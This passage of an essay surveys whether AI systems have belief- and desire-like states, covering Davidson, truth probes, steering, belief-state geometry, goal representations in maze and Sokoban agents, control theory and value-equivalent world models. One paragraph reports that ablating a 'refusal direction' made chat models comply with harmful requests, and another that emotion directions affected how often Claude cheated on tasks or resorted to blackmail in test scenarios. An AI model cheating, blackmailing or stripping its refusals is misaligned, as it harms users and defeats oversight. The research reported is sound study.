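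Some researchers would object to any attempt to infer a model's beliefs and desires. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a satirical dialogue by Jessica from January 2026, a speaker tries to explain how she inferred language models' utility functions from their decisions and reported beliefs. The audience rejects the terms "beliefs", "subjective distributions" and "belief-like representation", and her time runs out before she has presented anything. Her best reply is that the beliefs people report also depend on how you ask, and often fail to explain what they do. That is true, and it is also a reason to ask a person or a model in several ways before fitting a utility function to the answers.

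### Davidson on ascribing both together

Donald Davidson ran laboratory experiments on decision theory in the 1950s. He came to think that we can ascribe beliefs and desires only together, and only to a creature in whom they form a pattern we find largely rational. He treated the meaning of a speaker's words as a third unknown. In 1980 he used Jeffrey's theory to sketch how an interpreter might work out all three by finding which sentences a speaker would prefer to be true.

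The theorems support much of this. Choices constrain beliefs and desires jointly, and every method for separating the two needs an assumption that the choices don't supply, such as that utility doesn't depend on the state or that the rate of mistakes is known. Armstrong and Mindermann's four robots show why Davidson insisted on assuming rationality. Without some such assumption, any desire is compatible with anything the agent does.

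Davidson was relaxed about whatever remained undetermined, and compared it to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. The comparison fits the zero and unit of Ann's utilities, but not Mrs Smith's decision about whether to have the operation, because a chance of 1/2 and a chance of 2/3 give her different information. She can ask her husband what he thinks. As Davidson would say, she has to interpret his answer too, but she has known him for years and has much more to go on than his bets.

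The theorems also don't show that beliefs and desires are inseparable inside the agent. The learning program R-Max stores transitions in one table and rewards in another. Its choices may fit many other pairs of beliefs and desires, but an engineer can still read the transition table without looking at the reward table. With a neural network, the engineer would first have to find out whether its internal activity contains anything like either table.

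## Looking for the two inside trained networks

A trained neural network has thousands or billions of weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next, but no transition table. Training adjusts all the weights together, and none has a label such as "corridor to flat 12". In 1990, the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that some networks contain no beliefs of the kind that common sense describes.

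### One set of weights for every belief

Their argument starts from the assumption, behind everyday explanations, that each belief is a separate state that can move someone to act while another has no effect. Alice wants to send some emails and talk to her research assistant, and she believes she can do both at her office. When she sets off, we can ask whether she is going for the emails, the assistant or both. The question makes sense only if one of her beliefs can move her to act without the other.

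Ramsey, Stich and Garon then trained a small network that seemed to have no such states. It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They coded sixteen sentences as strings of ones and zeros, including truths such as "Dogs have fur" and falsehoods such as "Cats have gills", and trained the network to give an output near 1 for truths and near 0 for falsehoods. The trained network also classified some new sentences correctly, such as "Cats have legs". But it stored all sixteen sentences in the same 68 connections. When they trained another network on these sentences plus "Fish have eggs", its weights differed from the first network's throughout, and they could not identify a part that stored the extra fact. It therefore seemed meaningless to ask which stored fact had produced a given answer. They concluded that if human memory works like this network, people don't have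 beliefs as common sense conceives of them.

The philosopher Andy Clark replied that Ramsey and his co-authors should have looked at the activity of the hidden units instead of the weights. The weights mix together what the network has learned about different sentences, but each sentence also produces a pattern of activity in the hidden units, and similar sentences produce similar patterns. Ramsey and his co-authors had anticipated this reply and objected that beliefs persist when they aren't in use, whereas a pattern of activity lasts only while the network is processing a sentence. Alice, for example, believes that her office has a computer even when she is asleep. In 1994, Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel challenged a different step in the argument with an example of a network in which one stored representation could be causally active while others stored in the same connections were not.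 For Dennett, who finds beliefs in patterns of behaviour, it doesn't matter how the network stores what it has learned.

Forster and Saidel's reply matters most to an engineer. The definitions of belief-like and desire-like states require each state to have its own function, but two states can have separate functions without separate storage, just as radio stations share the same air but can be jammed individually. Researchers can now investigate whether a particular network has such states. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) reports increasing evidence that large language models come to use simple, sparse representations even for complex tasks, and that single neurons or a few dimensions of activity can mediate a behaviour. A network with four hidden units is therefore a poor guide to what a large one contains.

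### Reading a belief with a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are roughly words, and turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers. The list passes through a series of layers along a path that *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls the residual stream. Each layer computes results from the list and adds them to it, and components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. The numbers at any point are the model's activations. They change with each text, while the model's weights normally stay fixed after training.

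A probe is a separate, simple classifier that reads a piece of information from these activations. To train one that detects truth, researchers go through four steps:

1. They collect sentences that they know to be true or false, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary".
2. They run each sentence through the model and record its activations, *h*, at one layer.
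3. They adjust a list of weights, *w*, and a constant, *b*, until *w*·*h* + *b* is positive for the true sentences and negative for the false ones.
4. They test the result on new sentences.

The probe never receives the sentences themselves. If it succeeds, *w* is a direction in activation space along which the activations for true and false sentences separate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that Lennart Bürger and colleagues trained this way, which worked best on the middle layers of small models such as Llama-3-8B.

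A probe can fail because it reads the wrong activations. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), truth probes trained on the outputs of attention heads consistently beat those trained on whole layers. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that, while a model was still working through a long chain of reasoning, simple probes predicted its eventual answer little better than chance. Probes that combined activations from many tokens succeeded on the same models, so the information was present but not reliably held in any single token.

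A probe can also decode information that is present in a model's activations but that the model doesn't use, as Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see how the model's behaviour changes. They can erase the information, copy in activations from another text (patching), or add a multiple of *w* to push the activations in one direction (steering). In Millière and Buckner's example, when researchers erased the information about whether a noun was singular or plural, the model got worse at choosing between "is" and "are".

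*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) applies steering to something closer to belief. It identifies a direction in a model's activations that separates answers the model internally treats as right from those it treats as wrong. Pushing the activations towards "wrong" just after the model had answered made it more likely to produce facts that would check the answer, such as the birthplace of the person it had named, and to take the answer back. A change of belief should have these effects, so they are better evidence that the steering changed a belief than a change in the single word "true" or "false" would be.

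### Four criteria for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for counting a representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

A representation is accurate if what the probe reads from it is mostly true on subjects where we would expect the model to know the truth. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's probes appeared to meet this standard in 2023, but they used no sentences containing "not". In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested the same sort of probe on sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences.

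Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe a later finding by Bürger and colleagues that could explain this drop. Models seem to have two directions related to truth, a general one, *g*, and another, *q*, that reverses when a sentence contains a negation. In simplified form, a sentence moves the activations away from their average by

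*t* × (*g* + *n* × *q*)

where *t* is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and *n* is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. In a set of affirmative sentences, *n* is always 1, so a probe can't separate the two directions and learns their sum, *g* + *q*. On a true negated sentence, it then gives a score of (*g* + *q*)·(*g* − *q*), which equals the squared length of *g* minus the squared length of *q*. If the two are equally long, the score is 0 for true and false sentences alike, and the probe can only guess.

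Coherence requires that the beliefs we read off fit together. If a probe gives a high score to "Paris is in France", it should give a low one to "Paris is not in France". It should also give "the cup is to the right of the dog" the same score as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Azaria and Mitchell's probes also fail this requirement. Collin Burns and colleagues had trained probes on coherence alone, with no labels for truth, but Herrmann and Levinstein argue that too many properties besides truth are equally coherent. For example, a probe that detects whether most Westerners believe a sentence could still give consistent scores.

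A representation is uniform if the same method of reading it works on every subject. A probe that could read the relative size of numbers but not the locations of cities would fail this test. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that even affirmative and negated statements about cities could have different truth directions. Model size seems to help, as a researcher quoted in *How well do truth probes generalise* found that probes carried over to new kinds of statement better in the larger LLaMA-2 models than in the smaller ones.

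Finally, the model has to use the representation as a belief when working out what to write. Suppose someone going out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If we push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, it should stop recommending the umbrella and perhaps suggest the newspaper. If its advice stays the same, the representation fails the test. A network can contain information it doesn't use. In 2021, Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy found that probes could read properties of a sentence from networks trained on tasks where those properties were only random noise.

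Herrmann and Levinstein point out a complication with the test for use. A model that aims to inform us and one that aims to deceive us will both do better with true beliefs, but they will write very different things. So we can't say exactly how a changed belief should affect the output without assuming something about the model's goals. Davidson's point that we can ascribe beliefs and desires only together therefore also applies to a network's internal states, at least for this criterion.

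Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four criteria to a range of language models in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the residual stream and on single attention heads, and tested use by steering. The large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probe's direction reliably changed models' behaviour. Coherence was only moderate. Uniformity depended on the training sentences, and probes trained on varied data found directions that held across subjects. The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads. They conclude that the models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which requires only that a state do roughly the job of a belief.

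This is the most direct test of the four criteria so far, and a fairly good result for belief. But a probe trained on settled facts might have found a direction for "widely accepted" rather than "true", and steering along it could also change the output. Sentences about popular misconceptions would help distinguish the two, if the model had learned that the popular view is wrong.

### Tracking a process that no one can see

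Researchers who use truth probes have only a rough idea of what they are looking for. Another line of research starts by calculating exactly what an ideal predictor would have to track. For example, a machine might print a stream of letters and have a hidden state that changes with each letter. An observer can only assign a probability to each state the machine might be in. These probabilities form a belief state, as in the tiger problem, except that the observer only predicts and doesn't choose actions. In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on the output of such machines and found that the networks' activations encoded these probabilities.

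Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, asked whether ordinary language models do the same without any training on the machines. They used forty machines from four families, three of which they designed themselves so that the machines were unlikely to be in the models' training data. They gave each of six open models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, sequences of 20,000 letters from each machine. The models' predictions improved rapidly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters, then levelled off. The researchers trained probes on a fifth of the last 5,000 positions and tested them on the rest.

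At the best layer, the probes' *R*² was between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the machine. An *R*² of 1 means the probe recovers the probabilities perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always giving their average. When the researchers shuffled the correct answers among the positions or replaced them with random probabilities, the probes recovered almost nothing.

A model that seems to represent a belief about the hidden state might only be representing its prediction of the next letter. Suppose a machine is equally likely to print F or Q in state 1 and in state 2, but state 1 leads to a state that always prints F and state 2 to one that always prints Q. An observer who is 90% sure of state 1 and one who is 90% sure of state 2 will make the same prediction about the next letter, but for the letter after it they will give F a probability of 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. Balcells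 and colleagues chose most of their machines so that different beliefs could give the same next-letter prediction, and found that the activations held more information about the beliefs than the predictions could explain. In one family of machines, beliefs and predictions carry the same information, and there they found no extra information, as expected.

They then patched or steered the part of the activations that the probe had identified. When they set it to match the correct belief state, the model predicted about as well as before. When they set it to match an unrelated belief state, its predictions became much worse. The main weakness is that they selected machines that the models could already predict well, so the results don't show how often language models form such states. The smallest model, Gemma-4-E2B, also did noticeably worse on some machines.

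These states are belief-like by the definitions used for thermostats and robots. They carry information about something outside the model and change with the evidence. The model uses them, but only to predict letters. The evidence for belief would be stronger if the same states could also serve another goal, such as deciding when to stop the machine to win a prize.

### Goals in a maze and a warehouse game

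The study behind the CoinRun agents also trained networks to guide a mouse through a maze to cheese. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When it is placed elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the corner. In 2023, Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues examined one of these networks and found eleven channels, each a grid of activations laid out like the maze, that were most active where the cheese was. By setting a high activation elsewhere in one of these channels, they could often send the mouse to that spot. Their control was only partial because the network represented the goal in several places.

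"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" describes the channels as representations of a goal, which seems right given how they affect the mouse's movement. But the channels also change when the cheese moves, as a record of its position should. They do both jobs, much like the hen's food call. An engineer who wanted the mouse to *avoid* the cheese could not achieve this by editing the position in the channels, because the network uses a position only to steer the mouse toward it. She would have to change how the rest of the network uses the position.

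Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes easily get stuck in corners, so planning ahead helps. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning. They trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes could read both in advance, and the network refined its plan as it went on computing. Editing the plan changed the player's route. A program that learned without a model can therefore learn to plan, which is one more reason not to infer what is inside an agent from how it was trained.

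In Sloman's terms, these are plan-like states. They serve the desire to get the boxes onto the marked squares, which Bush and colleagues' probes don't isolate. Isolating it would be hard because a probe learns from contrasts, such as true sentences and false ones, and in Sokoban the aim is the same on every level. No activation has to vary with the aim, so it may be present only in the weights, in how the network turns a view of the warehouse into a plan. Ramsey, Stich and Garon's description still seems apt for such an aim.

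### What changes a language model's choices

Language models make contrasts easier to find because they can take on a different task with every prompt. Friedman and Duede discuss two internal states that the philosopher Iwan Williams has compared to intentions. One is a function vector, which researchers calculate by averaging the outputs of certain attention heads while the model works from examples of a task. If the examples pair words with their opposites, adding the vector to the activations for a new text can make the model give opposites there too. The other comes from Anthropic's study of rhyming in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Before starting the second line of a couplet, the model already had activity for a word that could end it, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model ended the line with a different rhyme. Williams finds that such states have some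 but not all of the marks of intentions.

Refusals give the clearest case in which a belief-like state can be separated from the behaviour it leads to. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in each of thirteen chat models that controlled whether the model refused a request. Removing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This direction could have been a belief that the request was harmful or something closer to an urge to refuse. In 2025, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues distinguished the two by finding a separate direction for harmfulness. Steering along it led models to treat harmless requests as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of whether the request was harmful.

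The harmfulness direction is a good candidate for a belief-like state. The refusal direction is less convincing as a desire-like one because it seems tied to a single kind of output, like the warehouse register that held "forward two metres". If it represented a desire to prevent harm, we would expect strengthening it to do more than produce refusals. The model might also warn someone, suggest a safer method or ask what the request was for.

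Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that directions representing emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 altered which activities the model preferred and how often it cheated on tasks or resorted to blackmail in test scenarios. These states influence the model's choices, but that doesn't make them desires for what it chooses. A bad mood, for example, can make a person turn down an invitation without being a desire to stay at home.

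Other work looks for preferences directly. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to models' choices between pairs of outcomes, then trained probes to predict those utilities from the models' activations. The probes worked better in larger models. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, gave models pairs of invented profiles with graded attributes and compared the attribute that a model said had mattered most with the one its choices implied. The choices followed a predictable structure, so they were not just arbitrary picks that the model then justified. Neither result settles whether the model wants the outcomes. The utility probes may be detecting a belief that people usually approve of an outcome, which would predict the same choices.

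### Why desires are harder to find than beliefs

The evidence is stronger for belief-like states than for desire-like ones at nearly every step. Researchers can label a sentence true or false without knowing anything about the model, and for the letter machines they can calculate the right belief state exactly. They can't use the facts to check what a desire probe reads, because of a desire's direction of fit. They can only label the training examples by what the model chooses or says it prefers, and if those choices came from a false belief or the wording of the question, the probe will learn that instead.

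Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reach a similarly uneven verdict. They argue that language models satisfy five conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representation: their internal states carry information about the world, cause behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. Their main example is a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Using probes, it was possible to identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, although the training data included no description of the board.

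Goldstein and Levinstein also require stable dispositions to act for beliefs and desires in the full sense. They ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They find the way models play games suggestive but not decisive evidence. Their position is more cautious than Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's case for language agents, which can rely on goals written in a text file.

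Inconsistent choices aren't conclusive evidence against desires either. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, point out that a system can have a capacity and still fail to show it. Models have miscounted the letters in "strawberry", partly because they receive the word as a few tokens, not as separate letters. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark often answer "two", although they know it was Noah's ark. Grzankowski and colleagues defend ascribing beliefs and desires to models, in an undemanding sense of those terms, unless there is good reason not to. But the more often we excuse a model for not acting on a supposed desire, the less ascribing that desire helps us predict what the model will do.

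David Chalmers offers a way to do this research without first settling what counts as a real belief. His 2025 programme, propositional interpretability, aims to explain what a system is doing in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that a file is in a certain folder. One goal is "thought logging", which means recording all of a system's relevant attitudes over time. Current methods are far from this. A probe detects only what someone trained it to detect, but a thought log would also have to include attitudes no one had thought to look for, and record whether each was a belief, a desire or a supposition.

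Chalmers has also proposed the term "quasi-belief". A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a system that believes it, and quasi-desires work the same way. The definition follows Dennett's approach but leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. It is useful for a programmer who only needs to know whether a model thinks it is writing code for Windows or Linux. It doesn't help researchers find the state inside the model that produces the behaviour, because it only covers the behaviour itself.

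Friedman and Duede doubt that internal methods can identify beliefs or desires without much more study of behaviour. Their best argument uses Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent, and reason and argue on that basis, without believing it. An accepted claim guides what she does, fits with the other things she accepts and can concern any subject, so it could meet most of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. Belief responds to evidence and stays the same from one context to another, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. To tell which a model has, we would have to vary the evidence and the stakes and see how it behaved.

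Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever use a list of features that desires usually have, such as disposing us to act for what we want, to believe that it is good and to notice information about it. To have desires, a system needs enough of these features but not any particular one. Friedman and Duede think that observing a system across many situations will be important for finding these features, and that even perfect access to its internals may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

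A probe's results don't determine how they should be interpreted. In the Othello studies, the results changed greatly depending on whether researchers labelled the squares as black and white or as the player's own and the opponent's. But behaviour alone fits many pairs of beliefs and desires, as the theorems about choice show, and an intervention can sometimes decide between them. A model that refuses a request because it takes it to be harmful may write the same sentence as one that refuses for some other reason. Zhao and colleagues could tell these apart because they changed one internal state at a time and then looked at the behaviour.

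### Whose states they are

A model that writes dialogue for a flat-earther must represent that the character believes the earth is flat, without treating the claim as true. If a probe finds "the earth is flat" in the activations, we need to know whether this is the model's own belief or the character's.

Some internal states seem to separate what a character believes from what is true. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), researchers trained probes on stories in which a character's belief could differ from the facts. The probes could identify the facts from many attention heads, but for most heads they did no better than a simple baseline at identifying the character's belief. For one group of heads in the middle layers, they identified it with over 80% accuracy. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* describes how Llama-3-70B-Instruct handles stories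 with two characters who each change the state of an object. The model marks each combination of character, object and state by order of appearance, and looks back to that marker when a question calls for the information.

The separation does not require a network to have one store for each believer. In *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models sentences like "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red". They found that the colour sits in the same kind of slot whether it is Anna's belief or the truth, and that a separate mechanism selects which of the two the question is about. When they copied the part of the activations that carried Anna's belief to where the model was about to report reality, the answer moved 87% to 95% of the way towards Anna's belief in three models. The selecting mechanism hardly transferred.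 A probe that found only the slot would read "blue" correctly but would not show that the belief was Anna's.

The same difficulty applies to the assistant that users talk to, since a developer trains the network to produce that character's side of a conversation. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) discusses the view that the assistant's mental states are mere role play, and that we can talk about them as we do those of a character in a novel. One objection it discusses is that role play normally requires someone to play the role. That doesn't show that a network must have beliefs and desires of its own, separate from the assistant's. If steering a state changes what the assistant pursues across many tasks, the state is desire-like in the system that produces the assistant, whether or not we say that the network itself wants anything. The paper rejects both the role-play view and outright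 denial that models have mental states in favour of a third framework, on which models may be minimal cognitive agents with belief- and desire-like states that come in degrees.

How long a state lasts also matters. A model's weights are the same in every conversation, while its activations belong to one conversation. One copy of a model may be treating it as true that a user's file is in a certain folder, while another copy has no information about that user. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* found that what a model treats as true while giving an answer often differs from what it has stored. The objection to Clark about Alice asleep applies here too, because a long-standing belief should be in the weights, and most probes read activations.

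How to correct a fault depends on which answer is right. If a delivery company's assistant wrongly treats flat 12 as empty in one conversation, a sentence of accurate information may be enough. If it does so because its instructions describe a character who thinks the flat is empty, the company should rewrite the instructions. If the mistake comes from training, it will return in every new conversation until somebody changes the weights. The same is true of an unwanted goal, except that researchers know less about what to look for.

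## When goals shape what an agent represents

In many problems, the best way for an agent to gather, store or interpret information depends on its goal. Engineers usually expect an agent's beliefs to stay the same when they change its goal, and control theorists have proved that, for one class of problems, keeping them the same doesn't make the agent any worse.

### Where separation costs nothing

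Suppose the delivery robot has to stay on the centre line of a corridor. It is *x* centimetres to the right of the line, it makes a steering correction *u*, and a random drift *w* pushes it off course:

*x′* = *x* + *u* + *w*

A sensor measures *x* with a random error. The sensor error and the drift both follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, with a variance of *v* for the error and 1 for the drift. Each step adds a penalty of *x*² for being off the line, plus *ru*² for steering. Initially, *r* and *v* are both 1.

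The best controller has two parts. The first, a Kalman filter, predicts *x* and then moves the prediction towards the sensor reading by a fraction of the gap between them, called the filter gain. The second, a steering rule, multiplies the corrected prediction by the control gain and steers that far back towards the line.

The engineer finds the control gain by solving *P*² = *P* + *r* and calculating *P* ÷ (*P* + *r*), where *P* measures how fast the total future cost grows with *x*². She finds the filter gain by solving *S*² = *S* + *v* and calculating *S* ÷ (*S* + *v*), where *S* is the variance of the prediction error. If *r* and *v* are both 1, *P* and *S* are both 1.618 and both gains are 0.618. If the robot predicts that it is 4 cm off the line and the sensor reads 9 cm, its new estimate is 4 + 0.618 × 5 = 7.09 cm, and it steers back by 0.618 × 7.09 = 4.38 cm.

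Now she raises the cost of steering, *r*, to 4. *P* becomes 2.56, the control gain falls to about 0.39, and the robot steers back by only 2.77 cm. The filter gain stays at 0.618 because *r* doesn't appear in its equation, so the robot still estimates that it is 7.09 cm off the line. If she instead makes the sensor noisier by raising *v* to 4, the filter gain falls to 0.39 and the control gain stays at 0.618.

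Control theorists call this the separation principle. It holds because the expected value of *x*² is the square of the estimate plus the variance of the estimate's error. Steering moves the robot and the estimate by the same known amount, so it can't change that variance. The controller can therefore treat the estimate as if it were the true value of *x*.

The principle requires linear dynamics, a quadratic cost, Gaussian noise and a single controller that remembers everything relevant. Some failures of these conditions are mild. For example, if the left wall is glass, a squared cost no longer fits, and the robot should keep further to the right when it is less sure of its position. The filter still doesn't need to take the cost into account, as long as it outputs its uncertainty along with its estimate.

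### Acting to find out

The separation is weaker when the robot's actions affect what it can learn. Suppose a mechanic has repaired the steering and may have wired it backwards. The robot's position now follows

*x′* = *x* + *bu* + *w*

where *b* is 1 if the wiring is right and −1 if it is reversed. The robot gives each a probability of 0.5, so on average steering has no effect. A controller that treated this average as the truth would never steer, and would never find out which way the wiring goes.

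A sharp turn of 3 cm would almost certainly settle the question, because it would move the robot 3 cm to one side or the other, and the drift is usually only about 1 cm. But the turn adds 9 to the expected squared distance from the line, as well as the penalty for steering. The robot should accept this if it has a thousand steps left, because without steering its drift will keep accumulating, but not if it has only one step left.

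In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum called this problem dual control, because each action both moves the system and provides information about it. Two robots with the same initial beliefs but different objectives may soon have different beliefs about the wiring, because only one of them found it worth testing. As in the tiger problem, the objectives affect what evidence a robot collects but not how it should interpret that evidence.

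### When one controller leaves a message for another

In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen showed that separation can fail even with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, if two controllers have different information. In a warehouse version of his example, a trolley starts at a random position along a track, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 metres. One robot, the pusher, knows exactly where the trolley is and can move it, at a cost of 0.04 times the square of the distance moved. A second robot, the collector, then gets a position reading with a standard error of 1 metre and has to stop beside the trolley. The total cost also includes the square of the distance by which the collector misses.

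If both robots follow linear rules, the expected cost is at least about 0.96. They can reduce it to about 0.40 if the pusher always moves the trolley to the nearer of two places, 5 metres to the right or 5 metres to the left. The collector can easily tell these places apart despite its poor sensor, so the pusher's action also works as a message.

This changes what the collector should believe. If the pusher leaves the trolley alone, a collector that reads 3 metres should estimate the trolley's position as 25/26 × 3 = 2.88 metres, but if the pusher uses the two places, the same reading means the trolley is almost certainly at 5 metres. The best rule for the pusher depends on the cost of pushing. If that cost rose from 0.04 to 1, using the two places would cost about 10, and the pusher should leave the trolley roughly where it is. An engineer who changed the cost would therefore have to change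 how the collector interprets its sensor readings.

A single robot with limited memory has a similar problem, because what it stores now limits what it can infer later. Suppose it can keep only one yes-or-no fact about its battery. If its trips use 30% of a full charge, it should record whether the charge is above 30%, and if they use 60%, whether it is above 60%. A robot that has stored only "above 30%" can't work out later whether it had enough charge for a longer trip. The fact it stored depends on its goal, as does the belief McCarthy ascribed to a thermostat, that the room is too cold.

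### Models that keep only what matters for reward

A learned world model also has limited capacity. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people use the term for everything from video generators to learned simulators, and that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. Designers therefore have to choose what it should capture. They usually train the model to predict what happens next as accurately as possible. According to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), this can waste capacity on aspects of the environment irrelevant to the task.

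*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) proposes judging a model by the calculations it will be used for. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if a planner looking one step ahead would calculate the same values from both.

Value-equivalent models can make very different predictions. Suppose a faulty lift takes the delivery robot to the first or the third floor with equal probability, and never to the second. With today's parcels, the first floor is worth 10, the second 8 and the third 6. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking the lift is worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6) = 7.2. A model in which the lift always goes to the second floor also gives 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. For today's deliveries, this model is as useful as an accurate one, although it predicts something that never happens.

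Tomorrow there are no parcels for the first floor, so that floor is worth 0. The lift is really worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 6) = 2.7, but the false model still gives 7.2. If the stairs are worth 5, a robot with the false model will wrongly take the lift.

The second day's values also show how extra goals can correct a model. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ be the probabilities of reaching each floor. To match the first day's value, a model needs

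10*p*₁ + 8*p*₂ + 6*p*₃ = 8

Any model in which *p*₁ and *p*₃ are equal satisfies this, including the false one. A model that also matches the second day's value must satisfy 8*p*₂ + 6*p*₃ = 3, and only the true probabilities satisfy both equations.

Grimm and colleagues prove in general that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as we add policies and value functions, until only the true model remains. A building with 20 places and 5 possible actions in each has a transition table with 1,900 independent numbers. If the policies together cover every action, 20 suitably independent value functions are enough to determine the whole table. They also find that a model fitted to some value functions works for any weighted sum of them, so the robot can handle some new goals without retraining.

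The experiments compared models of limited size, some trained to predict transitions and others trained for value equivalence. The tasks included moving between four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, and their advantage was greatest at the smallest sizes.

The best-known program of this kind is DeepMind's MuZero, which learned chess, Go and Atari games without being given their rules. Its world model predicts rewards, values and its own choice of moves, and its training doesn't require it to reconstruct the board. Grimm and colleagues suggest that MuZero performed well partly because its training involved many policies and functions. But Jinke He and colleagues found in 2023 that its model was poor at evaluating policies unlike those it had learned from.

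Such a model is still belief-like by Sloman's definition, since a planner uses it to pursue a goal. It also changes with the evidence. If the lift starts going to the third floor every time, further training will lower the value it predicts for the lift. But interpreting the false model as a belief about floors would be misleading. Its prediction of "the second floor" means only that the lift leads somewhere worth 8, and that value depends on today's parcels as well as on the lift. A model is more useful as a store of beliefs when it can serve more goals without retraining.

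### Telic states

Amir and colleagues go further and propose that an agent's goal determines which states it represents. They take the idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century. He argued that we class different objects as cups because they serve the same purpose, such as drinking, and not because of a similarity that exists independently of us.

Their definition starts from experiences, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. Let *A* and *B* be two probability distributions over experiences, such as the results of two different policies. A goal *g* ranks all such distributions. If *A* is at least as good as *B* and *B* is at least as good as *A*, the two are equivalent for that goal, written *A* ~ *B*. A telic state, from the Greek *telos* (end or purpose), is a set of all the distributions that are equivalent to one another. If Δ(*H*) is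 the set of all distributions over experiences, the agent's state representation is

*S*(*g*) = Δ(*H*) / ~

which means Δ(*H*) divided into these sets.

In an example from Amir and colleagues, someone is planning a walk to the park and has six possible routes. If she only wants to get there, the six routes form a single telic state. If she also wants a coffee on the way, they form two, one of routes that pass her favourite café and one of routes that don't. The goal both divides the routes and ranks the resulting groups. This is why they claim that the descriptive and evaluative aspects of a world model arise together.

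The example shows that a goal can determine which distinctions are worth making, but not that it determines the facts. Whether a route passes the café depends on the streets, and the walker has to know which routes pass it before she can sort them. For simplicity, Amir and colleagues assume that the agent already has a fixed model of its environment, and leave aside how it acquires or updates one. If the café moved, the walker would have to sort the routes again, even though her goal had not changed. The model of the environment she would use to do this looks like an ordinary belief-like state.

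Telic states also group together different things that are equally good. If the walker likes the library as much as the park, going to either belongs to the same telic state, and she needs some other record to know which one she is heading for. The same problem arose with the faulty lift, where a model that tracked only value could represent the second floor in the same way as an even chance of the first and third.

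Amir and colleagues add a tolerance for agents that can't detect tiny differences, which creates a further difficulty. Suppose three policies have a 50%, 54% and 58% chance of reaching the café, and the walker ignores differences of up to five percentage points. The first policy is then equivalent to the second, and the second to the third, but the first isn't equivalent to the third, so the policies no longer divide neatly into separate states.

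Sloman made the more modest point that what an agent perceives depends on its purposes. A thirsty person may see a stream as water to drink, while someone in a hurry may see it as an obstacle. This is compatible with separate belief-like states. An agent may notice the stream because of one purpose and then use its position for others, as it could with the position of the apple on the branch. A telic state defined only by the first purpose might not preserve the stream's position.

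### Why capable agents need accurate models

An agent that has to achieve many different goals must represent more of its environment than one with few goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an accurate world model can be recovered from the policy of any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals. They present this partly as a reply to Brooks, who had argued that robots can do without a world model.

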